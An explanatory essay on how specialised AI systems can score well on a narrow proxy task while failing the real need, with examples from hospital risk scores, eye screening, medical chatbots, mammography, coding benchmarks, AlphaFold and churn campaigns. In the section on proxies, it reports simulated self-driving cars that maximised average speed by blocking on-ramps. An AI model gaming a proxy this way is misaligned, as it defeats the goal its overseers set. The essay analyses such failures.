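# Solving the wrong problem: how specialised AI systems can do a narrow task well and miss the need behind it

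## How a need becomes a task that a machine can optimise

Most of the AI systems that banks, hospitals and shops use are specialised. A lender's model scores loan applications, a hospital's model scores patients, and a video site's model ranks clips. To make such a system, builders define one problem, the task, precisely enough for a computer to work on it. Then they use machine learning, which fits a program to past examples, to find a program that does the task well. The need is the real-world result that people wanted when they paid for the system, and it is usually broader than the task and harder to measure. A system can become very good at its task and do little to meet the need.

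Data scientists call turning a need into a task "problem formulation". *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank deciding whom to lend to. The bank cares about "creditworthiness", and somebody chose the probability that a borrower misses a payment as the stand-in for its model to predict.

### A hospital commissions a risk score

Suppose a hospital's board thinks too many patients die on the general wards. The need is to reduce these deaths, which have many causes: night shifts are short of nurses, infections spread, some patients go home too early, and some get worse for hours before anyone notices. The board decides to work on the last of these, late recognition, because software seems able to help.

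Next, the hospital has to choose which decision to improve. Its rapid-response team can visit ten patients at the start of each night, and the board wants a better list of ten. To draw up the list, the data team has to choose a quantity to predict, and it proposes the chance that a patient will get seriously worse within 24 hours.

The hospital's database has no column for "seriously worse". This is a construct, a concept that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives the "healthcare need" of a patient and the "authenticity" of a student's writing as other examples. The database does record the time of every emergency transfer to intensive care, so the team writes a 1 beside each past patient who was transferred within 24 hours and a 0 beside everyone else. That 1 or 0 is the label, or target variable, the recorded value that the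 model is trained to predict. Scores for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are based on similar labels.

Training also requires a loss function, which measures how wrong each prediction is. Under log loss, a common choice, a patient to whom the model gave probability p adds −ln p to the total if their label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. For a patient who did go to intensive care, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gave a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Training makes many small changes to the numbers inside the model, which on the whole reduce the average loss. The formula doesn't include deaths, so they affect the model only to the extent that they coincide with transfers to intensive care.

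Finally, the data team tests the trained model on records it had kept out of training. The model might score 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. This means that when one patient who went to intensive care and one who did not are picked at random, the model ranks the first higher 88% of the time. The board is pleased, and the rapid-response team starts its nights with the ten patients at the top of the list.

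The score of 0.88 measures how well the model predicts transfers to intensive care. The held-back records have the same sort of label as the training records, so any fault in the label is also in the test. A patient who died on the ward before anyone arranged an intensive care bed has the label 0, and the model's test score goes up if it ranked that patient near the bottom. Even a score of 1.00 would not rule out faults in the label, or show whether a visit would have helped the ten patients ranked highest or whether the team actually visited them.

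The hospital could have chosen differently at almost every step. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) shows how one goal, keeping customers from leaving, can become at least four tasks: predict who will leave, predict when, sort customers into groups, or recommend what to do for each customer. The paper reviews 18 published methods for turning a business problem into a machine-learning specification, and divides the process into seven stages, from framing the problem to planning deployment. The methods were weakest at the stage of choosing the machine-learning task. Fifteen of the 18 list a task or an algorithm among their outputs, but none gives strong guidance on how to derive it, and only four give partial guidance. These ratings are the reviewers' own judgements, although a second reviewer who separately scored six of the methods agreed on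 that stage every time. So when the hospital went from "whom should the team visit?" to "who will go to intensive care?", it probably had little guidance beyond the experience of the people involved.

Real projects are also less orderly than the hospital's. The fifteen data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed often started with the data they already had, tried one target variable, then reconsidered and tried another.

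### What people want and what they measure

Let V stand for what people want, and M for what they measure and optimise. For the hospital, V is lives saved, and M during training is accuracy at forecasting transfers. The usual reason given for relying on M is that it has risen and fallen with V in past data, often closely.

Even a perfect correlation between a measure and the need behind it does not guarantee that maximising the measure is safe. Suppose the board, encouraged by its score, makes "transfers avoided" the target for the whole ward programme. It has already tried five changes to ward routine, which avoided 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 transfers a month and prevented 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 deaths. The correlation between transfers avoided (M) and deaths prevented (V) is exactly 1. A sixth option is to forbid ward doctors to send anyone to intensive care, which avoids all 40 of the month's transfers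 and causes, say, 12 extra deaths. The ban has the highest M, so anyone who chooses by M alone will choose it. The old data were accurate, but they held no information about an option that nobody had tried.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint on catastrophic risk, makes the general point using the same letters, M and V. A correlation between M and V describes outcomes observed under some past way of acting. Maximising M means choosing among actions, so what matters is the M and V that each action would produce. A positive correlation in past outcomes therefore does not imply that the best action for M is also the best for V.

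Something close to the ban on transfers has turned up in simulation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger crowd of human drivers. V was the total commute time of all vehicles, counted as a negative number, and M was average speed. With the self-driving cars following a standard model of human driving, the two were clearly correlated. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway flowed freely and the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. V fell from about −2,300 under ordinary driving to about −57,000. (The tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it goes by the name of Goodhart's law.)

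Medical trials often judge a drug by a surrogate outcome, an early or easily measured result that stands in for a later one. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a disturbance of the heartbeat. Patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that patients on the drug had a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. In such reversals, the treatment may do harm by a path that bypasses the surrogate, a hidden factor may drive both the surrogate and the true outcome, or the patients whose surrogate improves may be different people from those whose health improves. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that in cancer trials, candidate surrogates usually predict the true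 outcome when one compares patients, but less often when one compares treatments, which is the comparison a hospital needs when choosing what to do.

A stand-in can still work well. *PROXIMA* (2026) tested early engagement measures as substitutes for later results in online experiments, using two public datasets, from advertising and recommendation, and 80 simulated experiments. Decisions based on the early measures agreed with those of an "oracle", an ideal judge, 98.4% of the time on average. Whether M and V moved in the same direction mattered most for good decisions, more than how strongly they correlated. These results are encouraging for the kinds of changes tested, but they provide little evidence about an option as far from ordinary practice as a ban on transfers.

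There is also a condition under which maximising M is provably safe, or nearly so. Put M and V on the same scale, and suppose they never differ by more than some amount ε, whichever option one looks at. Call the best option for M "m" and the best option for V "v". Then, as Sienicki and Sienicki show,

V(v) ≤ M(v) + ε ≤ M(m) + ε ≤ V(m) + 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because m has the highest M. The option chosen by M is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. This guarantee requires the limit to hold for every option, and a small error on past cases does not show that it holds for the cases that optimisation will reach. In the hospital's data, two avoided transfers went with one prevented death, and on that conversion M was exactly right for all five changes the hospital had tried. For the ban, M predicts 20 deaths prevented, but the ban actually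 adds 12 deaths, an error of 32.

### The error of the third kind

Statisticians had a name for solving the wrong problem, an "error of the third kind", long before machine learning was common. Their textbooks describe an error of the first kind, rejecting a true hypothesis, and an error of the second kind, failing to reject a false one. Several people have since proposed a third kind, with different meanings. Mosteller (1948), in *A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population*, meant correctly rejecting a hypothesis for the wrong reason. In the 1960s, Henry Kaiser used the term for correctly finding a difference but getting its direction wrong, and *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) still uses it that way.

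The sense that fits the hospital comes from Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*. Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defined the error as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". People often replace "problem" with "question", as *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* does. The original word is better because, in Kimball's account, the statistician usually does answer the client's question, but that question has little bearing on the client's problem.

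One of Kimball's cases concerns an engineer who brought a statistician 19 particle sizes, running from 25.6 down to 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance when the method could not detect anything smaller. The statistician, who was busy, handed over a paper on normal distributions with one end cut off. This was a sound answer to the question, but the 19 figures were not a sample of particles. The engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage exceeded each of 19 diameters. The percentages were the data and the diameters were fixed points on a scale, so the problem called for a different method. The mistake was discovered only because one of the engineer's calculations fell far outside the range of a printed table. Kimball inferred from such lucky catches that people hear about errors of this kind only when somebody has corrected them.

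Kimball blamed poor communication between consultant and client. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* instead blames the habit of replacing the researcher's question with one that is easier to handle mathematically. An article in *Significance*, a statistics magazine, reports a remark attributed to George Box that distinguishes a "big approximation" from a small one. The big one lies between the problem people want to solve and the problem they write down. The small one lies in solving the written problem, and the hospital's 0.88 measures only that.

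The idea then moved into systems theory, the study of problems as wholes with interacting parts. In 1972, *Dialectical Decision Theory* proposed structured conflict between opposing views as a way to avoid solving the wrong decision problem. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined the error as a probability, namely how likely it is that people have solved a different problem from the one they needed to solve. Their method compares how the value of a situation changes across a set of ways to represent it. The method is limited because people must first supply that set, and they may not think to include the right formulation.

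Calling something the "wrong problem" also assumes some agreement about the need. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, retells a fable by the systems theorist Russell Ackoff about an office building where people complain about slow lifts. Engineers propose more lifts, faster lifts or computer control, but each option is too expensive. A junior member of staff suggests mirrors in the lobbies, and the complaints stop, because the people waiting had been bored. Dunn says the engineers made an error of the third kind, which means solving the wrong problem. That is right if the need was to keep tenants content, but a tenant who was late for meetings would say the same of the mirrors.

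### Wrong task, bad model or changed conditions

Even if the task was well chosen, deaths on the hospital's wards may fail to fall because the model is bad at forecasting transfers, in which case its test score on held-back records will be low. Or the model may have been good until conditions changed. For example, if the hospital opens a new unit for patients who are very ill but do not quite need intensive care, some patients who would once have been labelled 1 will now be labelled 0, though their pulse and blood pressure are the same. The data team can detect this by recomputing the score on recent records, and retraining may fix it.

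Even when the task is wrong, a model can pass both checks, scoring high on old records and on new ones, while people go on dying. One way to detect this is to imagine that the model predicts every transfer correctly and that staff use its list exactly as planned. If the deaths would continue much as before, no improvement to the model will help. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that more reliable optimisation can even make things worse. They also warn against blaming the objective for every failure, since a trained system does not always maximise the objective it was trained on.

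The hospital's chain can break in several places. The board may work on late recognition when most of the deaths come from thin staffing at night. It may improve the list of visits when the decision that matters is how soon a surgeon comes. The data team may predict who will get worse when the rapid-response team needs to know whom a visit would help. The label may record who got an intensive care bed rather than who needed one. The loss function may give a missed patient and a false alarm equal weight when the doctors would accept ten false alarms to catch one more patient. Strong optimisation of the model or the ward's monthly figures may produce a high M in a way that never appeared in the old records. Once the score is on every screen, staff may start using it to decide who can go home.

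## Solving one part of a larger problem

Suppose late recognition does kill patients on the hospital's wards, the label is sound, and the model finds nearly everyone who is about to get worse. Deaths may still hardly fall, because recognition is only one of the things that have to go right. A nurse also has to see the alert, the rapid-response team has to be free, and intensive care has to have a bed, so the value of a better model depends on these too.

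### Two calculations

As an illustration, with invented numbers, take a software project that needs 100 hours of work. Writing the code takes 36 hours. Everything else, such as agreeing on what to build, reviewing the code and releasing it, takes 64. A new tool makes the writing ten times faster, so the 36 hours shrink to 3.6 and the project takes 67.6. The speed-up for the whole project is

1 / (0.64 + 0.036) ≈ 1.48.

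Amdahl's law describes how much faster a whole task becomes when one part of it speeds up. It is named after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If a step takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. In a 100-hour project with 36 hours of coding, a tool that wrote the code instantly would make the project only 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times faster. Making the coding ten times faster would save 32.4 hours, but a second tenfold improvement would save only 3.24. Cutting the other 64 hours by a fifth would save 12.8.

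The formula holds those 64 hours constant, but they may change. Writing code faster can give colleagues more code to read and more faults to find. If that adds 32.4 hours, the project takes as long as it did without the tool.

In medicine, it is often more useful to count the patients who get through every step. In another example with invented numbers, 1,000 people have a treatable eye disease, and a screening test detects it in 95% of them. Half of those detected go on to see a specialist, and treatment succeeds for 80% of those who do, so 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 380 people benefit. With a better test that detects 99%, 396 people would benefit, which is 16 more. If the clinic instead kept the old test but got 70% of detected patients to a specialist, 532 would benefit, which is 152 more than the original 380.

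Improving referral helps more, partly because referral has more room to improve and partly because each percentage point gained there adds more benefit. An extra point of referral adds 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 points of benefit, while an extra point of detection adds only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The team that built the better test could still truthfully report that it had cut missed cases by four fifths.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

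Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if untreated. Google built a deep-learning system that looks for it in photographs of the retina. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand to see how the system fitted into their work. The clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

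The system addressed a real delay. Beede and colleagues report that nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and emailing the normal-looking images to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks. Results usually came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying images by instant message, but answers still usually took days. A program that grades a photograph before the patient leaves could remove most of that wait.

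The program often gave no grade. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and, to keep it accurate, had set it to reject images below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review, reporting on the work of Beede and colleagues, said the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off. Some nurses believed that the rejected images showed no disease, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit them. The clinics also had to upload the images for processing. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. and a connection so slow that the clinic screened ten people in two hours.

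The quality threshold protected the program's accuracy by rejecting difficult images, but patients whose images were rejected had to travel for the next step. If, for example, the program detects 95% of the disease in the images it accepts, and rejects a fifth of images whether or not the eye is diseased, it detects only 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the disease on the day of screening. Its detection rate calculated from accepted images alone would still be 95%.

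A deep learning system screened for diabetic eye disease accurately in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients in the national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Measured against retina specialists, the system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening retinopathy. The programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for reasons including disease, ungradable images and poor vision. The benefit of those referrals depended on how many of the 2,412 then saw a specialist and got treatment, which the accuracy figure does not measure.

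The clinic study is old, and better cameras or lighting might fix many of the problems it found. Because it relied on observation and interviews, it is better evidence of how the steps interfered with each other than of how many patients were worse off as a result.

### Chatbots and the people who consult them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can now pass medical licensing exams. When someone at home with a bad headache uses one to decide whether to go to hospital, the person and the model have to get information across to each other. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people and models do this.

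Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each had a language model to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in the fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

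The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The group without a model did better, with 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. People with a model were right about what to do next less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without one.

Information was lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the chats, well short of 94.9%, which suggests that people had left out details the models needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only partial information. People then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and people were barely better than chance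 at picking the correct ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The 94.9% accuracy in naming conditions is also the wrong measure for many purposes. Patients can manage without the name of their condition, but they need to know where to go, and the models working alone got that right only 56.3% of the time. Better conversations with these models would have helped, but even perfect ones would have left people with a lot of bad advice.

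Two tests without human participants did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions, while people using it scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores were at best weakly related to those of real people.

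The trial took place between August and October 2024, and its models are now far behind the best. Its participants also acted out a scenario and had no real symptoms to worry about. One of the researchers, a GP, later wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on how well they decide what kind of care a patient needs. When the patient had not given enough information, the models often recommended non-urgent care instead of asking for more. They also often classified urgent cases as non-urgent. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient says and the tidy case description that most tests start from. Doctors close this gap by taking a history.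 The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

Having the model take the patient's history seems to help a lot. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a medical chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information by asking follow-up questions or requiring a longer conversation, and they were about 28% more accurate on average. The versions with standard medical questions had the right diagnosis among their top five 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those that made up their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors also proposed diagnoses for 517 of the conversations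 after reading the transcripts. The chatbot's diagnoses were more accurate, but the doctors couldn't ask questions of their own.

This is good evidence that a better interview fixes many of the problems in the first half of the conversation, where the patient informs the model. It provides little evidence about the second half, where the model informs the patient, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, whereas Bean and colleagues scored what people concluded from the chat. Only Bean and colleagues had a comparison group without AI.

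### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, MASAI, that compared this with AI-supported screening. The trial's analysis included 105,915 women, with 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

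The trial measured different things that are easy to confuse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The rate of false alarms was the same in both groups, about 15 for every 1,000 women without cancer.

Another measure is the number of interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues define these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They matter because they include the cancers that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening was not worse on this measure,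 and it succeeded.

The third outcome is deaths, for which the trial has no results yet. A rough calculation shows why the first two results cannot substitute for data on deaths. The interval cancer rates imply that about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the standard group had a cancer found between screenings. Combined with the detection rates, they also imply that screening found roughly 339 cancers with AI and 262 without. AI-supported screening therefore found about 77 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer women had an interval cancer.

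Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the other 66 or so were therefore probably cancers that would have gone undetected in the standard group and caused no trouble during the follow-up. Some would have grown and become harder to treat by the next screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and those women will have had treatment they did not need. Nobody can yet tell how many of the 66 were of each kind. The AI group had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics, which is encouraging because those are more dangerous.

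Even so, this trial is much stronger evidence than an accuracy score on stored images, because it compared two complete ways of screening, including the radiologists' work, and followed the women afterwards. AI support can also reduce the time radiologists spend reading scans. Where radiologists are scarce, that alone could let a programme screen more women.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers usually check code by running automated tests, and most benchmarks for AI coding agents do the same. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, an agent gets a real problem reported in an open-source project and has to write a change that fixes it. The change succeeds if it passes the tests. In a real project, a maintainer (one of the people who look after the code) would also have to accept it.

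METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the two standards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each one. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and this time accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

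Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. Many of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the code, and some did not fix the reported problem.

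A rejected code change can still save work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff closely reviewed 15 of its attempts and found none that a project could have used without changes. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. But METR estimated that a person could finish those four in an average of 26 minutes each, whereas the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours. The estimated average repair time across all 15 attempts was 42 minutes. At that average, starting from the agent's attempt would make the job up to 1.9 times faster, before counting the time needed to read and understand the agent's work. METR calls the repair times very rough, and the staff who estimated them had not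 written the original code.

The agents in both studies had one attempt and none of the feedback that human programmers normally get, and METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the comparison is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) show in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that agents have improved a great deal since. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now succeed about half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The old acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to whether a maintainer would accept an agent's code today.

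Models still do better at work that can be checked than at other work. In the same round of tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Results also vary by task in OpenAI's own research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, without human help, agents succeed an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Agents are improving quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they finished 46% unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. But as with the 100-hour project, the kinds of work that agents still fail at will take up a growing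 share of people's time.

### When the part is the bottleneck

Narrow problems can still be worth solving. Sometimes one step holds up the rest of a project. If writing code took 90 of the project's 100 hours instead of 36, the same tenfold improvement would make the whole project 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, times faster. A component can also be useful in thousands of projects, and a modest gain in each may add up to more than a complete solution to any one of them.

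Protein structure prediction is probably the best example. Proteins are long chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. DeepMind published the method in 2021, and by 2022 a free database held predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who worked on AlphaFold, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

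AlphaFold had a very narrow task, which was to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It mattered so much because biologists in many fields had been stuck at this step and already knew how to use a structure once they had one. For some proteins, nobody had managed to determine a structure at all. Amdahl's law doesn't cover that case, because the predictions made new work possible as well as speeding up old work.

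Drug developers have gained a more limited benefit, which is that a predicted structure can be good enough to help them search for molecules that will attach to a protein. In *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*, Lyu and colleagues (2024) searched very large collections of molecules by computer for ones that would fit two proteins found in human cells. In laboratory tests of the most promising molecules, about as many attached to the protein when the search had used AlphaFold's structure as when it had used a laboratory one. As of 2026, drug developers routinely start from a predicted structure when no laboratory one exists.

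Most of the time and failures in drug development come after the target protein's structure is known. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials are never approved. *Why 90% of clinical drug development fails and how to improve it?* (Sun et al., 2022) attributes 40% to 50% of these failures to drugs that did not work well enough in patients and about 30% to toxic effects. A molecule can fit its protein perfectly and still fail because blocking that protein does nothing for the disease or because the molecule also harms the liver. The protein's structure is not enough to predict either problem. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, goes somewhat further than earlier systems by predicting how a protein and a drug molecule fit together, but this does not show whether the drug will help patients.

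Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop and finding the structure takes six months of that. Removing that step would make the whole process about 1.04 times faster. The benefit could be larger if good structures lead chemists to better molecules that fail less often, but it is too early to know. A company that picked a new target when the first predictions came out in 2021, and took the usual ten years or more, would get its drug approved in the 2030s. The small number of AlphaFold-based medicines in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AlphaFold will matter little to patients. The Nobel Prize is also weak evidence of how much they will benefit.

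### When a better component helps the whole

The first condition is that the component improves a step that currently limits the result. If the goal is to save time, this is a step that takes up a large share of the work, and if the goal is to help more patients, it is a step at which many of them drop out. Builders can often check this before they train anything by working out what would happen if the component were perfect. In the eye-disease example, perfect detection would raise the share of patients who benefit from 38% to 40%, so a better test can add at most two percentage points unless it also changes something else.

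The steps that follow an AI system's work need enough capacity to use its extra output. Suppose a better model correctly identifies 30 patients who need a visit, but the hospital's rapid-response team can see only ten. The model may help the team choose which ten to see, but the hospital needs more staff to reach the other 20. This was less of a problem for AlphaFold because thousands of laboratories were ready to use the structures it predicted.

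People also have to be able to use what the component produces. In Bean and colleagues' trial, a correct diagnosis halfway through a long chat was little help to people who left it out of their answer. Code that works but has no documentation leaves a maintainer with another half hour of work. Sometimes it is better to redesign the component than to ask more of its users, and Breda and colleagues did this by having the chatbot lead the interview.

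Finally, the gain has to be bigger than any loss it causes elsewhere, which is harder to achieve when the gain is small. In the eye-disease example, raising detection from 95% to 99% adds 1.6 points of benefit. But if the new test also sends more people to specialists unnecessarily, waiting lists will grow and some patients will give up. A fall in completed referrals from 50% to 48% would be enough to cancel the improvement. In the worst case, a risk score doesn't change what anyone does, so the next number in the chain is zero and there is no benefit.

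## Predicting an outcome when the need is to choose an action

A hospital with enough nurses and beds to act on every warning can still send its rapid-response team to the wrong ten patients. The model lists the patients most likely to get seriously worse. Some of them will get worse whatever the team does, because they are waiting for an operation or dying of something nobody can treat. A patient further down the list, at moderate risk, has a slipped oxygen tube that a visit would fix in two minutes. To choose well, the team needs to know how much a visit would help each patient, and the model doesn't predict that.

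### Baseline risk and treatment effect

Let Y be 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y(0) if nobody acts and Y(1) if somebody does. X stands for everything the records show about the patient, and E means an average over people with the same records. Then:

- Baseline risk is E[Y(0) | X], the chance of the bad outcome if nothing is done.
- The treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the change in that chance if somebody acts.

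Since Y = 1 is a bad outcome here, a helpful action has a negative effect. An effect of −0.12 means 12 fewer bad outcomes for every 100 people.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two rules for rationing help. One gives help to people whose baseline risk is above a threshold, and the other to people whose expected benefit is above a threshold. The two rules choose the same people if those at highest risk also benefit most. This would be true of a pill that cut everyone's risk by a fifth, since it would lower a 60% risk to 48% and a 5% risk only to 4%. But baseline risk is the risk without the pill, so data on untreated people cannot show whether the pill cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion.

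Data on treated people are incomplete too, because nobody sees both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person. If a patient gets a visit and recovers, the record doesn't show whether the patient would have recovered anyway. No database can record which patients a visit helped, so a data team that starts from the data it has will tend to predict who gets worse.

Even baseline risk is harder to estimate than it seems. According to Liu and colleagues, the more common practice is to pool all past records, whether or not anybody acted, and predict the outcome Y from the mixture. Patients whom the hospital's team rescued last year have the label 0, so the model learns that patients like them are fairly safe. This influence of past decisions on the outcomes in the data is called decision dependency. It also makes a model go out of date when the decisions change. For example, a court's risk score trained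 on records from before a bail reform may overestimate the risk of people arrested after it.

### A thousand retention offers

Companies often try to predict which customers are about to leave (known as churn) and offer those customers a discount. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 customers in each of three groups and can afford 1,000 offers.

| Customers | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Result of 1,000 offers |
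|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60% | 58% | 20 saved |
| Medium risk | 30% | 18% | 120 saved |
| Low risk | 5% | 7% | 20 lost |

If the company ranks customers by their risk of leaving, all 1,000 offers go to the high-risk group, and this keeps 20 customers who would otherwise have left. Sending the offers to the medium-risk group would save 120. In this example, ranking by risk does worse than handing out the offers at random, which would save about 40, the average of the three groups.

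It is also a reasonably good risk model. Sorting customers into these three groups would score about 0.78, compared with 0.88 for the hospital's model on the same scale. The customer score depends only on who leaves when no offer is made.

The pattern in the table may arise because many high-risk customers have already signed up with a rival or moved abroad, while medium-risk customers are still deciding. Some low-risk customers may have forgotten that they were paying for the service until the offer reminded them. If everyone accepts the offer, the company pays for about eight discounts for each medium-risk customer saved and 50 for each high-risk customer.

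### Customers who left after the company called

Contacting customers can drive them away. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, ran an experiment with a mobile-phone company in South America. They chose 64,147 customers who regularly spent more than their plan covered and would have paid less on a bigger one. The company phoned a random 54,089 of them, recommended a bigger plan and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months. It did not contact the other 10,058.

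Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers who got a call left the company, compared with 6.4% of those who got no call. At that rate, the campaign lost the company about 1,900 customers.

Among the 53,261 customers who turned the offer down, 10.1% left, compared with 6.4% in the group that got no call. Only 828 customers accepted the offer, and 5.9% of them left. The company could easily have taken that slightly lower rate as a sign of success, but the people who accepted had selected themselves and probably included few who were planning to leave.

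Ascarza and colleagues suggest two reasons for the harm. The call may have broken people's habit of staying with what they had. Customers who refused the offer were more likely to change plans later than customers who got no call (8.2% against 6.5%). The call may also have drawn attention to how much people had been overspending.

Ascarza and colleagues conclude that the call did most harm among customers who were already at high risk of leaving. It raised departures by 4.6 percentage points among those whose spending had been falling and by 2.4 points among those whose spending had been rising, though this difference was only weakly significant. The difference between customers with erratic and steady spending was similar in size and more reliable.

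The paper's figures suggest that falling spending was not a warning sign among customers who got no call: 6.3% of those with falling spending left, compared with 6.6% of those with rising spending. In the pooled data, where more than four fifths of customers had got a call, the rates work out at about 10.2% and 8.6%. A churn model trained on the pooled data would therefore predict that customers with falling spending are more likely to leave. If the company used the model to decide whom to phone, it would pick the customers for whom a call most increased the risk of leaving.

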